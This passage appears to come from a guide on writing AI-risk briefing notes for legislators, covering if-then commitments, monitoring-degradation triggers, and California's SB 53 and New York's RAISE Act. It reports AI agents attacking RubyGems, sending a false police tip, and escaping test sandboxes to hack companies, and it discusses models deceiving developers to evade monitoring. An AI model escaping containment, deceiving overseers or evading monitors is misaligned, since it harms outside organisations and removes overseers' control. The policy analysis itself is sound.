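Disclosure helps much less when people can't check a system's results. A tax agency could know exactly how a company trained its model and still not know whether the model was right about a particular taxpayer. The agency needs its own checkers, who could work through a random sample of cases each month without seeing the model's answers. If the agency can't afford them, or they miss too many planted errors, the legislature can instead limit how much the agency relies on the model, for example by forbidding it to refuse a refund based only on the model's output.

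When people can't foresee a system's actions, checking its results may come too late, because the system may do damage before there is a result to check. Nobody can write a rule against every surprising action, but officials can agree in advance which events would show that something was going wrong, and who would then do what.

None of these requests follows from the claim that people couldn't understand AI even in principle, so a witness can usually leave that claim out. She should also ask for something the recipient has the power to do. A state legislator can sponsor an amendment but can't negotiate a treaty with China.

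Disclosure can reveal that a safeguard is weakening without stopping the decline. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026), a Lawfare article, takes a firmer position: "Advances in AI capabilities cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability." Scrutability here means how far people can examine what a system is doing and why. The article starts from the incidents of 2026, which involved many more targets than Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents had sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini had broken out of another organisation's test environment and hacked several companies.

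The article's subtitle is "Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability", and the incidents make that claim plausible. Investigators have to establish what a system did and whether the company should have prevented it, which is much harder if the system left no readable record. But "cannot" sets a strict standard. Many improvements might make a model slightly harder to follow, and forbidding them all would sacrifice useful work to avoid tiny losses of scrutability. Legislators who liked the principle would have to decide how large a loss matters and who measures it.

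### Triggers and if-then commitments

They could write that decision down as a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance that sets off a stated action. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives triggers for AI a standard form: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if the protections aren't ready.

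Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10 percent, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps even a determined user from getting the advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

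People who disagree about how close the danger is can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability next year will expect the protections to begin then, while those who think it will never arrive will expect the commitment to require little more than the testing.

Testing for the capability is difficult because nobody can safely run the ideal experiment, which would give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they could make the weapon. Testers use easier tasks instead, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably a poor adviser, but a poor adviser might also do well. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by starting the protections when tests suggest the model is getting close to the capability.

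A company could use a similar trigger for reasoning that people can't follow. Suppose its reviewers read what a model writes, and testers plant attempts at sabotage to see how many the reviewers catch. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Experts judge that the model shouldn't work unsupervised on the company's security if reviewers catch fewer than 70 percent of the attempts. The catch rate has been falling by 10 points a year, and a replacement for the reviewers would take 18 months to build. With 400 planted attempts, chance can move the measured rate by about 3 points either way. The company should therefore start building the replacement when the measured rate falls to

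70 + (10 × 1.5) + 3 = 88 percent.

If it waited until the rate reached 70 percent, it would depend for 18 months on reviewers who were missing too much. It also needs a second trigger, at 73 percent, to take the model off security work if the replacement is late.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of decline. At 20 points a year, the same calculation gives 103 percent, so the company should have started already. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a May study in which AISI drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that oversight might degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the properties that make monitoring possible had weakened faster than AISI anticipated. Anyone setting such a trigger should probably assume a faster decline than the recent average.

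Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Even so, he argues that voluntary promises won't stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that developers need stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports some support for this. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

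Karnofsky also thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. This matters for claims that AI may exceed human understanding, because officials might come to depend, one department at a time, on answers they can't check, without any single event that would set off a trigger.

### What California and New York already require

Two state laws make some of these commitments compulsory. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the text of New York's. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do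 if it could. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for a report | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after establishing, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
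| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
| Official review of the law | Yearly from 2027, on which models and companies it covers | Yearly from 2028, on any part of it |

The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that such differences between states are in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

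Both laws let each company write its own "if" and "then". According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The company must then follow its own framework. In New York, failing to do so can cost it up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each later time. But under both laws, it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

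The first public dispute over this came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released a new coding model, and that OpenAI denied it. A company can more easily argue that it never crossed a threshold when the threshold is loosely worded.

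The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in the state's existing triggers. OpenAI's models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, yet KQED reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

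That fourth kind doesn't count if it happens during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this as excluding the test OpenAI was running. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test environment. The state would still have to show deception and a greater risk of catastrophe. A simpler trigger would be any unauthorised access by a model to another organisation's computers, even if no one was hurt.

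Incident reports also need evidence behind them. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence the company must keep. A witness worried about reasoning that nobody can follow could ask that companies be required to preserve everything a model wrote in the days before an incident. LaRoche also describes a newer Illinois law that requires annual independent audits, which would suit a witness whose claim is about checking.

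In August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to go beyond reporting and require companies to monitor new models during development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but adds that the protections may be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A legislator can get much of the benefit without putting smaller companies at a disadvantage by applying the rule only to the largest developers, as the sample note does.

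### Thresholds that go out of date

Any numerical threshold in a law can become wrong. The 10^26 threshold has the same weakness as the one in the Sanders-Casar pause, since it measures computation rather than danger. Karnofsky warned that many of the tests in use in 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should pause AI development now, as if they had promised in 2020 to do so once a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. Companies might reply that such a promise would have been a bad one, because deception in a staged experiment turned out to be less dangerous than people would have guessed. Either way, setting a condition for action achieves little unless somebody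 has a duty to respond when it is met.

Regular reviews help, but California's covers only the definitions that decide which models and developers fall under the law. It leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, which the Hugging Face case showed to be too narrow. A yearly review is also slow for this industry. AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

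Legislators could put the purpose of a threshold in the law and let an agency set the number, with the old number staying in force until a new one replaces it. But an agency under pressure can weaken the number quietly, without the vote a legislature would need. Legislators could also depend less on any one threshold. Transformer describes a proposal for a "blueprint" that would match a range of conditions, such as particular capabilities or harms, to possible policy responses. Some entries would go out of date, but officials could still use the rest.

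### How precise the forecast has to be

A witness can waste months narrowing a forecast that the decision doesn't depend on. The following figures are all invented. A safety measure would cost $50 million. If a certain AI disaster happened, it would cause a loss of $20 billion, and the measure would cut that loss by 5 percent, or $1 billion. On average, the measure breaks even when the probability of the disaster is

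$50 million / $1 billion = 5 percent.

If forecasters put the probability between 2 and 20 percent, policymakers still can't tell whether to adopt the measure, because it is a bad investment at 2 percent and a good one at 20. If the measure cost only $10 million, it would break even at 1 percent. The whole range would then support adopting it, and narrowing the range wouldn't change the decision.

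For the $50 million measure, the committee can work out how much a better forecast is worth. Suppose it thinks the disaster's true probability is equally likely to be 2 or 20 percent. Adopting the measure would lose $30 million on average in the first case and gain $150 million in the second, so adopting it now is worth $60 million on average. A study that revealed which probability was right would let the committee skip the measure in the first case and avoid the $30 million loss. That case has a 50 percent chance, so the study would be worth at most $15 million, and less if the disaster might happen before the results arrived.

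The committee should question the assumed 5 percent reduction in the loss as closely as the probability. If the measure reduced the loss by only 1 percent, the $50 million version would break even at a probability of 25 percent, which is above the forecasters' range. A witness with good evidence that her measure works may therefore be more useful than one with a narrower forecast. This calculation suits losses that a government could pay for and recover from, but it is much less useful for human extinction.

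The request in the sample note would take companies little extra work, since it adds one measurement to a report they already publish. That measurement would be worth having even if the best result stayed at 40 minutes, so the wide forecast of 60 to 240 minutes is precise enough to support the request.

### Testing the draft

Writers can't easily see how other people will misread their notes. Before sending a note, the writer should read it aloud once to a few staffers who don't work on AI. She should then ask each of them separately, without showing them the text, what the claim was, how sure she seemed, and what she wanted their boss to do. If they answer together, the later ones will tend to repeat the first.

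Even a handful of readers will usually expose the most common misunderstandings. If 30 percent of readers would misunderstand a sentence in the same way, the chance that at least one of five staffers does so is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. The chance falls to about 41 percent for a misunderstanding that 10 percent of readers would share.

A staffer who reads the sample note may report that the model can "think in secret for 40 minutes", when 40 minutes is how long a student would need to solve the problems. The author could then add, "This measures how hard the problems are, not how long the model worked on them."

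Some misreadings come from what people believed before they heard the note. M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues developed a method for finding these beliefs, which they describe in *Risk Communication* (2002). They call it the mental-models approach, and it has five steps:

1. Experts draw a diagram of what causes the risk and what can reduce it.
2. Researchers interview people with open questions, such as "Tell me about this risk", and compare the answers with the diagram.
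3. A questionnaire given to a larger group shows how common each belief is.
4. The researchers write a message about the gaps and mistakes that matter most for people's decisions.
5. They test the message on new readers and revise it.

One of their subjects was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Radon decays within weeks, so a homeowner can solve the problem by keeping more of it from getting in. But some people who knew radon was radioactive concluded that it would contaminate a house permanently, so they saw little point in testing for it. A leaflet that only explained how dangerous radon was could have made these people feel more helpless.

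A similar mistake could spoil the sample note. Some of the parliamentarians García Martínez briefed seem to have thought that programmers write an AI system's behaviour. A legislator who thinks this may wonder why the company doesn't just tell the model to write everything down, and conclude that no amendment is necessary. The full method can take months, but before reading the note to half a dozen staffers, a witness could ask them how they think a company controls what its model does. If several describe programmers writing rules, she should add a sentence correcting that and cut something else.

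### Judging someone else's note

A staffer who receives a note like this one could check it with these questions:

- Can you repeat the claim in one sentence, and does the test result support that claim or a different one?
- Which system did the testers use, when, and under what conditions?
- Who will decide whether the forecast came true, and on what date?
- If the admitted unknown turned out badly, would the writer want something different?
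- Can your boss do what the writer wants, and by when?
- Would the request still make sense at both ends of the forecast range?
- If there is a trigger, who measures it, who has to act, and when will somebody review it?
- Who would make or save money if your boss agreed?
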